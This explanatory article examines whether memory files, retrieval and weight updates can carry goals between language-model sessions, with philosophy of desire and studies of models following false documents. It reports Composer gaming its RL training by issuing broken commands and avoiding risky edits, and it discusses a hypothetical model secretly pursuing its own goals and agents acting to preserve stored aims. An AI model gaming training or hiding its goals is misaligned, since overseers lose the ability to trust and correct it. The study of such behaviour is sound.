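# Retrieved notes and weight updates as carriers of goals between language-model episodes

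## What can pass from one language-model episode to the next?

A language model is a program that continues a given text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a person. Each continuous run on a conversation or task is an episode, which most products call a session. When an episode ends, the software discards the text the model was working from, and the next episode starts without it. If an assistant appears to remember last week's conversation, a file, a database entry, or a change to the model itself outlasted that conversation. Anything that lasts in this way is called a carrier.

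Retrieved notes and weight updates plainly carry information from one episode to the next. It is less clear whether they can also carry motivation, so that a model starts a new episode already inclined to pursue an aim from an old one. This matters to anyone who oversees these systems, because a person can delete a line from a memory file, but nobody has a comparably simple way to remove a goal stored in a model's weights.

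### Weights, context and the fresh start

A language model computes its output only from its weights and its context. The weights are numbers that training sets, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The context is the text that the model can read while it produces its next output. From the weights θ and the context c, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), written p_θ(token | c). The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the computation. An instance, meaning the model as it runs in one episode, therefore keeps no store of its own between episodes. Two instances with the same weights and the same opening context start from identical probabilities and differ only in which tokens the software draws.

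When a language-model episode begins, the model's weights already hold grammar, facts, programming skill and dispositions such as a tendency to be helpful, but no trace of the previous session.

Even within a single conversation this dependence on visible text has odd results, as Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, demonstrated. In Hangman the host picks a secret word and tells the guesser where each guessed letter occurs. A model playing host may settle on a word in its hidden reasoning, but the standard chat interface throws that reasoning away before the next turn. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses the letter A. The rules demand a different answer for each word. The conversation is the same in both cases, though, so the model has one probability distribution over replies, and that distribution cannot be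 right for both. (The proof needs a freshly chosen word. A model whose training had fixed the same word for every game could play consistently, with its weights as the carrier.)

To test this, Baldelli and colleagues copied each conversation after four turns, asked one copy to reveal the word, and asked the others about five candidates that all fitted the clues. Models with only the conversation affirmed their own word and no other in 2 to 12 percent of Hangman games. With four existing memory systems, which store and look up past conversation, the rate was 0 to 14 percent. It rose to between 76 and 100 percent when the software had the model rewrite a private block of notes at every turn and put the notes back into the context. In a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, one of the four models stayed at 18 percent even with notes.

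The harness is the software that does this rewriting and reloading. It supplies the model's tools, starts its episodes and provides everything in a new instance's context at the start, including its notes. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical harness, Thea, which lets a model operate robots. On each turn, Thea assembles the context, calls the model, carries out the one action the model requests and appends the result. The task ends when the model replies without requesting an action. Some of the context stays the same throughout, such as the developer's standing instructions and the durable memory. Thea replaces the camera images and the summary of the scene before every decision. The user's instructions, the model's replies and the results of its actions accumulate, and when they near the limit of what the model can read, Thea replaces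 the older ones with a summary.

### One request, several carriers

Suppose that on Monday a maintainer, the person responsible for a software project, asks a coding agent to fix how the project handles dates. She adds that she wants the project to have few dependencies, which are outside packages that its code relies on. Each one needs updating and can introduce faults. The agent writes thirty lines of date code instead of installing a package, and the session ends. On Tuesday she opens a new session and asks for a feature that reads configuration files. She doesn't mention dependencies, and a popular package would do the job.

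Even without a memory feature, Tuesday's instance still has the project's files. The short list of packages and the hand-written date code suggest that the maintainer prefers few dependencies. The instance might follow that preference, or it might equally install the package.

A retrieval store would hold Monday's conversation, or facts extracted from it, in a database outside the model. Typically a second, smaller model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have nearby vectors. On Tuesday the harness converts the new request in the same way, finds the nearest stored passages and copies them into the context. One system that Baldelli and colleagues tested fetches ten passages at a time, and another fetches eight. The matching is the weak point for the maintainer, because her remark came up in a conversation about dates and its vector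 may not be near that of a request about configuration files. In that case the remark is not retrieved and has no effect on Tuesday.

A memory file that the agent writes itself requires no search. Before Monday's session ends, the agent saves a line such as "Maintainer wants few dependencies; prefer small helper functions." On Tuesday the harness loads the file into the context before the first request arrives, and the successor instance (the one that inherits the note) reads it like any other text there. The note's influence now depends heavily on its wording. "Did not install a date package" is also a true record of Monday, but it would guide Tuesday's choice far less.

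Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead of adding text to its context. Someone turns Monday's record into training examples, such as a feature request followed by a solution that adds no new packages, and uses a loss function L to measure how poorly the model predicts the solution. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size, and repeats this over many examples. On Tuesday, the model is less likely to produce the command that installs a package, even with no sentence about dependencies in its context. This tendency may affect only this project, all her projects, or everyone who uses the same weights, depending on the examples and on who receives the new weights.

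Small add-on adapters can narrow the last of these. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation, training leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and fits only a correction, W′ = W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction has 65,536. Because the adapter file is so small, the harness can load it only for the maintainer's sessions and unload it afterwards.

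Some experimental models have fast weights, parameters that change while the model processes its input, by a rule built into the architecture. During a session, these weights could hold some trace of a user's request. The software usually resets them when the session ends, so they carry nothing into the next one. A harness that saved and restored their values would make them a carrier between sessions, though nobody could read their contents as text.

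### What memory files contain

Published designs show what developers expect an agent to pass from one episode to the next. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) give the fullest example in *Is this machine playing?*. They placed thirteen copies of a coding agent on a simulated island for thirty hours with no assigned task. Every hour, the harness ended the session and reset the island, keeping only a folder of files.

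The researchers supplied one file in that folder, SOUL.md, which the agent was instructed not to edit. It describes a character who is "naturally curious" and gets "bored easily." A second file holds knowledge and techniques, sorted by topic, with tags that separate what the agent has verified from what it suspects. Its template has instructions to write for a future self who will "arrive cold" and to leave out anything that will soon be stale. A third file is a log of events, and each entry has a time, a one-sentence summary and a short paragraph of detail. The agent may add to the log but not rewrite it, and the log's template excludes plans. At the start of each session, the harness loads the character file, the knowledge file and the one-sentence summaries from the log. Five minutes before each reset, it prompts the agent to update its notes.

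In this design, the agent cannot change the motivational text, and neither of the two memory files has a place for goals. Long-running projects still appeared. One agent laid out a figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions. At the start of each session, it read the list of shapes it had already made and chose one that was missing. The other agents had the same weights and initial files but mostly spent their time differently, so the contents of the folder are the most likely reason this agent kept to its project. This does not show that the log was the source of the motive, since SOUL.md supplied curiosity again every hour.

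The evidence is firmer for skills, because Cloos and colleagues edited the agents' memory files. They gave the experienced agents and thirteen fresh ones the same one-hour tasks, and the groups differed only in the contents of their memory. The island starts with only enough blocks for two five-block towers, and more blocks appear when a rock lands hard enough. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the fresh ones. When the researchers erased every mention of getting blocks this way from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other tasks held steady. Another agent built taller towers after they erased a mistaken note that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead.

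Thea stores a goal only for the duration of a task. At the start of each task, the harness clears a record called Task Notes, which then holds the current goal, the phase of the work and a running list of events. When the task ends, one call to the model reads the record and selects what to keep. Knowledge useful across tasks goes into a file called MEMORY.md, and lessons about a single tool go into that tool's own file. The harness writes only entries that score above a confidence threshold. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the saved entry records that the user issues instructions in Chinese.

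In the maintainer's case, the system would rightly discard "Repair the date handling" on Monday evening. But the sorting step would probably class "Keep dependencies few" as a user preference, so it would appear in Tuesday's context. A design that discards goals at the end of each task can therefore still preserve a standing goal, one meant to guide work beyond the task in which it arose, if the sorting step labels it as something other than a goal.

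### What deployed assistants did in late 2026

Memory in commercial products at this point worked overwhelmingly by loading text. Anthropic documents two kinds of memory for Claude Code, its coding agent. The user writes files named CLAUDE.md, which hold build commands, conventions and "always do X" rules, and the agent writes its own notes based on the user's corrections and preferences. Both load at the start of every session. According to *Claude Code Memory*, a summary of the documentation on a personal website, only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's main notes file load.

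Anthropic says that the model treats such text as context rather than enforced configuration, follows long files less closely than short ones, and may follow either of two conflicting instructions. A maintainer who wanted to rule out new packages altogether would need a hook, which is a check that the harness runs before each action and that can block the action regardless of the model's output.

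According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT's memory draws on details that the user has explicitly asked it to remember and on information from past chats, though it does not retain everything from those chats. Users can also correct a summary of the information it has about them. One option there makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often, but OpenAI notes that the original source remains in place.

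Both companies have added consolidation, which reworks past records into a more compact form, and both describe it with terms borrowed from sleep. In Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature still in research preview, a job takes an existing memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions. Over minutes or hours, it writes a new store that merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new observations. The old store is left unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. The new store is still text, but a model has selected and rephrased its contents, so a remark the maintainer made once could become a general rule or be left out.

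Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reported that OpenAI has run a background process called "dreaming" over ChatGPT conversations since April 2025. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, the 2026 version raised factual recall from 67.9 to 82.8 percent and adherence to preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 percent. If adherence is the share of cases in which the answer followed the user's preference, a preference like the maintainer's still failed to shape the answer in more than a quarter of cases.

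Updating a model's weights based on its use was much rarer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the clearest documented case, Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes rewarded behavior more likely. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version of the model, converts users' reactions into rewards, computes an adjustment to all the weights, tests the result and releases it. A full cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

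Pooled training would be a poor way to carry over the maintainer's wish. If she deleted a package that Composer had installed, her reaction would be one signal in an enormous batch, alongside those of users who were glad to have the package, and everyone would receive the same new weights. Pooled training can, however, carry over tendencies that no user asked for. The team at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, and Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then didn't count against it. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught both habits, which no memory file would have shown, and changed the training to remove them.

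Elsewhere, use changed weights more slowly and less directly. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user's settings allow it, and that it excludes business and education accounts by default. This could change a later model for all its users, but it does not give each user a model trained on their own sessions. Cursor came closest to that, but in March 2026 it was still only exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations.

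## What is the difference between carrying a goal and carrying information?

Philosophers usually separate information from motivation by distinguishing beliefs from desires. A person who believes that it is raining may take an umbrella, stay at home or go out to enjoy getting wet, depending on what she wants. The Humean theory of motivation holds that every motivating reason pairs a belief with a desire, so a belief alone never moves anyone to act. If the same is true of language models, a note that supplies only a belief cannot motivate a later instance unless that instance already has something that works as a desire.

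### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

The theory's most prominent modern defender is Smith (1987), whose defense in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* relies on an idea called direction of fit. Suppose the maintainer believes that her project has five dependencies, but it has nine. Her belief is mistaken and she should change it. If she instead wants the project to have five, her desire isn't mistaken, and she can keep it and start removing packages. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, sets out the argument that Humeans base on this difference. Beliefs and other cognitive states have to fit the world, while the world has to fit motivational states. No single state can have both directions of fit, so no cognitive state can be a motivational state.

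Smith tries to define the difference without using the word "ought". A belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that p is false, while a desire that p tends to endure and to dispose the person to bring p about. But Law finds exceptions to both tendencies. Someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still believes they are equal, although they look unequal. And desires sometimes fade when people see no chance of fulfilling them, as the economist Amartya Sen suggested of Indian women who rated their health above men's although it was no better.

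Law mainly attacks the premise that no state can have both directions of fit. Suppose someone offers a man a fortune for believing that pixies are marching along the wall, and he manages it. He can, without contradiction, have both evidence against the belief and a financial reason to keep it. Law concludes that a single state can be subject to two sets of standards, so the Humean argument fails. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, thinks that Smith can then appeal only to simplicity, with the claim that states that are both belief-like and desire-like, which some philosophers call "besires", add nothing to our explanations. The Humean claim is therefore a disputed premise, and it would be a mistake to assume that a line in a memory file can't be both information and a goal.

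Another approach defines desires by how they dispose someone to behave. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on desire. A woman can crave a mango without being willing to shop for one, so the theory that grew from this remark requires only a disposition to get the mango. This action-based theory, which the entry describes as the most widely held, treats dispositions to act as the only essential feature of desire, with pleasant feelings and recurring thoughts merely accompanying them. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) widens the disposition to a characteristic pattern of acting and reacting. The paper rejects the view that desiring something means having a representation of it stored in a "desire box".

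Such accounts are convenient for language models, because researchers can observe what a model tends to do without settling whether it feels anything. However, their criteria may be too weak. Holton describes a compulsive man who switches on every radio he finds and takes no pleasure in it, and a character of Anscombe's who asks for a pin, says the wish has been satisfied and puts the pin down. Many people would hesitate to say that either of them wanted anything. The same doubt applies to the island agent that laid out figures session after session. Holton also points out that if anything that gets someone to act counts as a desire, the Humean theory becomes trivially true. The claim that notes carry goals would become trivial in the same way if it required only that a note changed what the agent did, so it needs stricter criteria.

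### Two notes about dependencies

Suppose one memory file contains the statement "The maintainer prefers few dependencies" and another contains the instruction "Keep dependencies few." If the maintainer explains that she disliked only one particular package, the statement is false and the agent should correct it. She can also withdraw the instruction, but nothing the agent finds in the project could make it false. If the agent finds forty packages, it should remove many of them and leave the instruction as it is. In grammar, then, the statement resembles a belief and the instruction resembles a desire.

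The effect of either line on the instance that reads it depends on the instance's training, not just on the line's grammar. An instance with "Keep dependencies few" in its context has the information that someone wrote those words, which it could disregard. It complies because training gave it a disposition to follow instructions that the harness puts in its context. The statement works slightly less directly. Training gives the instance a tendency to do what users want, and the note provides information about what this user wants. Together, they favor writing a small parser over installing one.

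The motivation in both cases is derived, meaning that its force comes from a trained disposition such as helpfulness and the note only directs it. People have derived motivation too. A courier who wants to be paid is motivated to reach whatever address is on the parcel. His motivation can be strong enough to take him through a storm, but he would have set off just as readily for a different address, and he turns back if the customer cancels.

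The courier's indifference between addresses suggests a way to look for derived motivation in a model. Write c for Tuesday's context without any note, n for "Keep dependencies few" and n′ for "Install packages freely". A model whose only relevant disposition is to follow notes should show

p_θ(install | c, n) < p_θ(install | c) < p_θ(install | c, n′).

If training had given the model its own aversion to packages, the middle probability would already be low, and n′ should raise it less. Real models will often combine the two, so the comparison shows a difference of degree. It also locates the disposition, because all three terms use the same weights θ and only the note changes.

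### Otto's notebook

The best-known philosophical case of a person who depends on notes is Otto, from Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, decides to go, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, hears the same news, recalls the address and walks there too.

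Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They add a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inward, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and therefore believes the museum is there. They find the case convincing because Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get the information, automatically endorses what he reads, and consciously endorsed it in the past. They are unsure whether the past endorsement is necessary.

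The relevant entry in Otto's notebook is an address. His wish to see the exhibition arises in his own head when he hears about it, and Clark and Chalmers explain his walk by an occurrent desire (one active at the time) together with a standing belief (one he holds even when he isn't thinking of it). The case therefore supports the claim that beliefs can be stored outside the head much better than it supports the same claim about desires. Clark and Chalmers discuss desires only in an aside, where they suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favorite meals might be a case of "extended desire". Chalmers later made a similar claim about his phone. *iPhone on the Brain* (2009) quotes him calling it "the repository of my desires, my plans", partly because it held a list of the dishes he liked at a restaurant in Canberra.

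Neither example is very persuasive. Chalmers's list of favorite dishes is information about his desires, and someone who isn't hungry can read it without ordering anything. If Chalmers stopped liking one of the dishes, the list would be wrong and he would edit it to match his taste, just as people correct a false belief.

A better candidate would be a line such as "Go to the museum on Saturday". Otto reads it on Saturday with no memory of the exhibition, and without it he would stay at home. The line is closer to an intention than to a desire, but Holton lists intentions among the states that plausibly motivate and yet differ from desires. The fact that the line goes unread all week doesn't count against it either. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of a parent who can be said to desire a meaningful relationship with their children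 even while asleep. If a person can have a desire while asleep, a further argument is needed to show that an unread note can't hold one.

Gertler argues in *The Narrow Mind* that the notebook affects what Otto does only by giving him an active belief. Twin Otto's notebook says 51st Street, but if he misread it as 53rd, he would walk to 53rd Street, as Otto does. Once the active states are fixed, the notebook makes no further difference. The same is true of a memory file, because a model given the same context computes the same probabilities whether the harness loaded a sentence from a file or the user typed it in.

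But Gertler accepts that her argument applies equally to dormant memories inside the brain, and she counts only active states as fully mental. By the same reasoning, a disposition stored in a model's weights that plays no part in the current computation has no better claim to be mental than an unread note, so her argument doesn't favor either carrier.

Gertler also imagines that Otto shares his notebook with a twin, Ingo. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the two men would then literally share beliefs, which Gertler finds troubling enough to count against the view. This kind of sharing is common with language models, because a harness can load one file into a hundred instances at once. A goal in that file would guide all of them, and a person could redirect them all by editing one line.

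Tuesday's instance meets some of the conditions that Otto meets. A file that loads at the start of every session is reliably available, but a retrieval store that misses the remark about packages is not. It is less certain that the instance automatically endorses its notes, since a model may not follow everything in them. The larger difference is that Otto still has his lifelong interests without his notebook, while an instance without its file has only the dispositions in its weights and whatever else is in its context.

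### Goals kept as sentences

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that some AI systems already store their desires as text. They define a language agent as a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores sentences that play the roles of beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The program gives the sentences these roles by fixing how the model processes them. It has the model summarize what the agent observes, adds the summary to the stored beliefs, and then prompts the model for a plan based on those beliefs and the stored desires.

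Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory that includes goals. The program records the resident's observations in a memory stream. It has the language model score them for importance, draw general conclusions from them, and plan each day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes. For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument, it is enough that Sam behaves as though he had a real desire and that people can find the sentence that causes this behavior.

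They expect large safety benefits from this, because a developer can state a goal in plain words instead of encoding it in a reward, and an overseer can read the files to find out what an agent is pursuing. They start by estimating about a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe through loss of control, given human-level AI. Language agents lower that to 0.05 or 1.9 percent, depending on how much they are assumed to help. The size of the drop comes from those assumptions, not from measurement.

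A stored sentence can determine which aim a model pursues, but only if the model's training disposes it to act on the sentence. Sam's sentence led to a day of campaigning because the underlying model, a version of GPT-3.5, was disposed to write plans that suited the character. A model with other training could treat the same sentence as a quotation or as background. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that human planning also rests on neural connections that nobody can read, yet people still explain each other's actions by desires. That seems a fair reply to the objection that the weights decide what the text does.

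The objection is harder to answer if the model has its own goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model, GPT-10, that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves its own goals. They reply that the model isn't told that its outputs control an agent. And because its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, it would have to store any long-term scheme in the memory files, where people could read it.

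Both parts of this reply now look outdated. The harness of a current coding agent lists the available tools in the model's context and carries out the actions the model requests, and Cursor retrains Composer on the reactions of Composer's users. The reply also overlooks inclinations in the weights. A detailed plan would have to go through a file, but an inclination would not, because every new instance starts with it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that at least one of them takes talk of AI goals literally, holding that current language models are agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. If that view is right, a goal in a file is added to goals the model already has, and may conflict with them.

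### Five tests for a carried goal

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) proposes a standard for goal persistence. A system meets it if it keeps its declared objectives across topics and sessions until it completes or revises them, puts accuracy and safety before pleasing the user, and openly records any change of objective. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments or thresholds. Natangelo also classes today's memory features as retrieval rather than retention, because the software replays notes into the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. This classification counts against notes before anyone has examined their effects. This reference uses its own five tests, described below, and a carrier may pass some and fail others.

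1. Does the aim guide cases the text does not mention? The maintainer's note concerns packages. On Tuesday the agent might consider calling an outside web service, which would also need upkeep and could also introduce faults. If it avoids the service for that reason, the note has given it more than a rule about one command.

2. Does the aim change the choice of means? Suppose the agent learns that its own parser would need two packages to run, while a ready-made one needs nothing further. An agent that aims at few dependencies should now install the ready-made parser. Ordinary information changes means as well, as the note about getting blocks did on the island, so the test has to vary the facts and check that the agent's choices keep serving the same aim.

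3. Does the aim hold against a contrary instruction? If the maintainer asks for a particular package, a good assistant installs it. Compliance doesn't prove that the aim is absent, since a stronger motive can outweigh a weaker one. It is more informative to see whether the agent mentions the cost, or goes back to avoiding packages on the next task. An agent that flatly refused would pass the test and would also be a worse product.

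4. Does the aim survive removal of the text? Someone deletes the line and starts a new session. She has to remove other traces of the preference too, such as the hand-written date code.

5. Does the agent act to preserve the aim? An agent with a standing goal has a reason to want later instances to share it. It might keep the line when a user asks for a shorter file, or copy it into the project's documentation. If it saves a goal only because the harness prompted it to update its notes, that is weak evidence. Unprompted or costly efforts count for more.

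Derived motivation can pass several of these tests. A helpful agent that knows what the maintainer wants can infer that she would dislike the web service, and may save her preference for next time without being asked. Passing these tests shows that the note guides behavior as a goal would. To find out why the note has this effect, an experimenter would have to replace it with its opposite or tell the agent that the maintainer never held the view.

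If the removal test were the only criterion, notes would by definition not count as carrying goals. Once the note and every trace of it are removed, Tuesday's context c is the same as if nobody had written the note, so unchanged weights give the same probabilities p_θ(token | c). This would hold even for a note that had governed every decision in the project for a year. A successful weight update also passes automatically, since there is no text to delete.

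Undoing a weight update is the equivalent of deleting the note, and it removes the trained aim too. For example, unloading the maintainer's adapter turns W + BA back into W. Clark and Chalmers make the same comparison for people and their tools, since taking away the external part lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. The removal test still helps an overseer who wants to know whether deleting a line will end a behavior. If the behavior continues, another carrier holds the aim, and she has to look for it in the project's files, a second copy of the note or the weights.

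## Do models follow retrieved text over what training taught them?

A retrieved note can conflict with what a model learned in training. Suppose training on public code has taught a coding agent to install a package for almost any routine task, but the maintainer has left a note asking for few dependencies. If trained habits usually prevail in such cases, a note can pass on only the goals that the model already tends to follow. Much of the research on this question concerns facts, because an experimenter can easily check whether an answer came from the retrieved text or from training.

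### How researchers set up a conflict

In a typical experiment, the experimenter first asks the model a question with no document in its context. The reply, correct or not, is the model's trained answer. In a new episode, the experimenter adds a passage that supports a different answer and repeats the question. The new reply may match the passage, the trained answer, or neither.

Two well-known experiments of this kind seemed to disagree. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) took passages that contained the right answer and swapped in a wrong name. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used fluent passages that argued for a wrong answer throughout. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares the results. In the name-swapping experiment, models kept their trained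 answers about 47 percent of the time, so they followed the passage at most 53 percent of the time. With the fluent passages, models followed the text about 96 percent of the time.

His explanation is that swapping a name leaves clues behind. If a passage about *The Dark Knight* names the wrong director but then describes Christopher Nolan's career, the details still point to Nolan. This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata didn't test it, since his own experiments used only short, assertive sentences. The two original experiments were also two years apart and used different models, which could account for some of the gap.

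### What decides whether a model follows the text

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers had been comparing three different situations. In the first, the model sees only a document and a question, and the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the model's own answer is also an option, and it matters how well training taught the fact. In the third, the task specifies which source to use, and that instruction can override everything else.

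He tested this with five models and 450 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame. For each question, he picked a wrong answer of the right type, such as another director's name, and stated it in one plain sentence. In one condition, the model saw only this sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the user wrote that a new source disagreed. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model followed the false sentence. For the condition with the model's own answer, the last two columns split the results by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

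| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Least-viewed third | Most-viewed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |

DeepSeek's drop is partly hedging, since about a quarter of its replies after committing matched neither answer. In a regression on the logarithm of page views, each 2.7-fold increase in views lowered the odds of following the sentence by 31 to 40 percent across the five models (β between −0.38 and −0.50). Gemini's effect was too small to hold up in a stricter analysis.

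The form of the earlier answer also mattered. When the user's message reported it ("You said ..."), Claude still followed the false sentence 94.2 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2 percent. A memory file resembles this condition more than the one in which the answer was the model's own previous turn, because a new instance reads an old conclusion as a report. If the result extends to notes, a saved conclusion would do little to stop a model from following a later document that contradicts it.

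Changing the instruction had a much larger effect. Jeripity Venkata took 100 of the questions and told the models either to rely only on the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Under the first instruction, every model followed the false sentence essentially always. Under the second, the rate was 6.1 percent for GPT-5.5, 7.6 percent for Claude, 11.8 percent for Gemini, 50.6 percent for Llama and 70.8 percent for DeepSeek. (His breakdown by fame implies that these figures leave out replies that matched neither answer.)

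So at least three of these models use whichever source the instruction names, rather than having a fixed preference for context over weights. A model that copies a false sentence when nobody has told it not to may also be acting on its training to follow instructions, by treating the sentence as something the user meant it to use.

The study has clear limits. Its single author scored replies by matching strings of at least six characters, which can miss short surnames. Most questions concern stable facts about films, books and other creative works. Some of the false sentences were absurd, including one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, an American senator. The models also answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly without a document, so many of the trained answers they abandoned were already wrong. This affected Llama's results most.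 When the user's message reported Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence in 83.0 percent of cases where that answer had been wrong and 56.6 percent where it had been right.

Whether a model follows retrieved text may depend on how changeable the fact is. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that her group could override what models had learned about stable facts more easily than about changing or disputed ones. Developers would want the reverse, since changing facts most need updating from outside. In her group's data, how often a fact changes predicted resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured change by the number of edits to a subject's database entry, perhaps because the number of edits is a poor measure of change when the fact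 is who directed a film. Augenstein also warns that tests with artificial passages exaggerate how often models reject documents retrieved by real searches.

Much of what a memory file holds doesn't contradict any fact the model learned in training. Training taught the model nothing about how many dependencies this maintainer will accept, for example, so her note about that can conflict only with the model's habits.

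### Adopting a document without comment

A model that follows a document could still mention that it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*. To avoid the problem of bad guesses, they kept only the 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that all five models answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a document supporting one wrong option. The tested models then had to choose an answer and justify it in a few sentences.

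The models usually chose the document's answer. Across these questions and two older test sets, they flagged the conflict in only about a third of their replies, and when they did, they were much more likely to keep the correct answer. The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model followed the false document without mentioning the conflict. In many cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B also pointed out the conflict and then gave the document's answer anyway. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their hidden reasoning than in the justification that a user would read.

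Luo and colleagues then placed the documents inside realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. As the documents became more plausible, the share of replies that flagged a problem fell from nearly all to about 25 percent. The models rated the plausibility, so experts might judge it differently. Still, this is worrying for memory files, where most mistakes are unintentional. For example, the island agent's false note about placing blocks would not look suspicious to an instance that had never placed one.

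Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that settle these conflicts, mainly among its attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is computing its next one. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) scored the heads of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, by how much each contributed to answers from the context and to answers from training, and identified "context heads" and "memory heads". When they gave the model two passages, one supporting each answer, it gave the trained answer 97.6 percent of the time, but it copied that answer from the agreeing passage instead of retrieving it from its weights. The weights can therefore determine which answer a model copies from a text, and the output alone doesn't show whether the answer came from the text or the weights.

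The heads' roles are not stable, though. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not make a model reliably favor its notes or its training.

### When a stored preference meets a trained default

A user's preference is more likely to conflict with a default the model learned in training, such as answering evenly or warning about dangers, than to contradict a fact. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on cases in which a stored memory should have made no difference to the answer. Each case combines a question with four to sixteen remembered facts about the user. In 200 cases, the risk is that the model will bring a memory from one part of the user's life into its answer to an unrelated question. In another 200, the question calls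 for an objective answer, and the risk is that the model will slant it toward a belief or self-image recorded in the stored memories.

The median model failed 53 percent of the cases of the first kind and 97.8 percent of those about slanted answers. These rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues ran an automated search for memories and questions that reliably caused failures, and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. The share of individual answers that were bad could be as low as 18 percent for the first kind and about a third for the second.

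Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, intrusions fell by a factor of two to twelve, so particular memories caused most of them. On identical cases, an irrelevant memory intruded 4 percent of the time with GPT-5.2 and 91 percent of the time with a reasoning version of Qwen3. How readily a note displaces a default evidently depends a great deal on the model.

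Models flatter users even without a memory feature, and Pulipaka and colleagues still found some slanted answers with memory switched off, though far fewer. The stored belief gives a model that already tends to please users something specific to agree with, so the slanted answers should not be described as notes overcoming training.

In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) changed one line of memory at a time, which makes cause and effect easier to see. He used 100 everyday questions, each with two or three pieces of information the user needs. In one, a user whose memory mentions an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and a good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. Two other models judged the answers, and a piece of information counted as missing only if both agreed.

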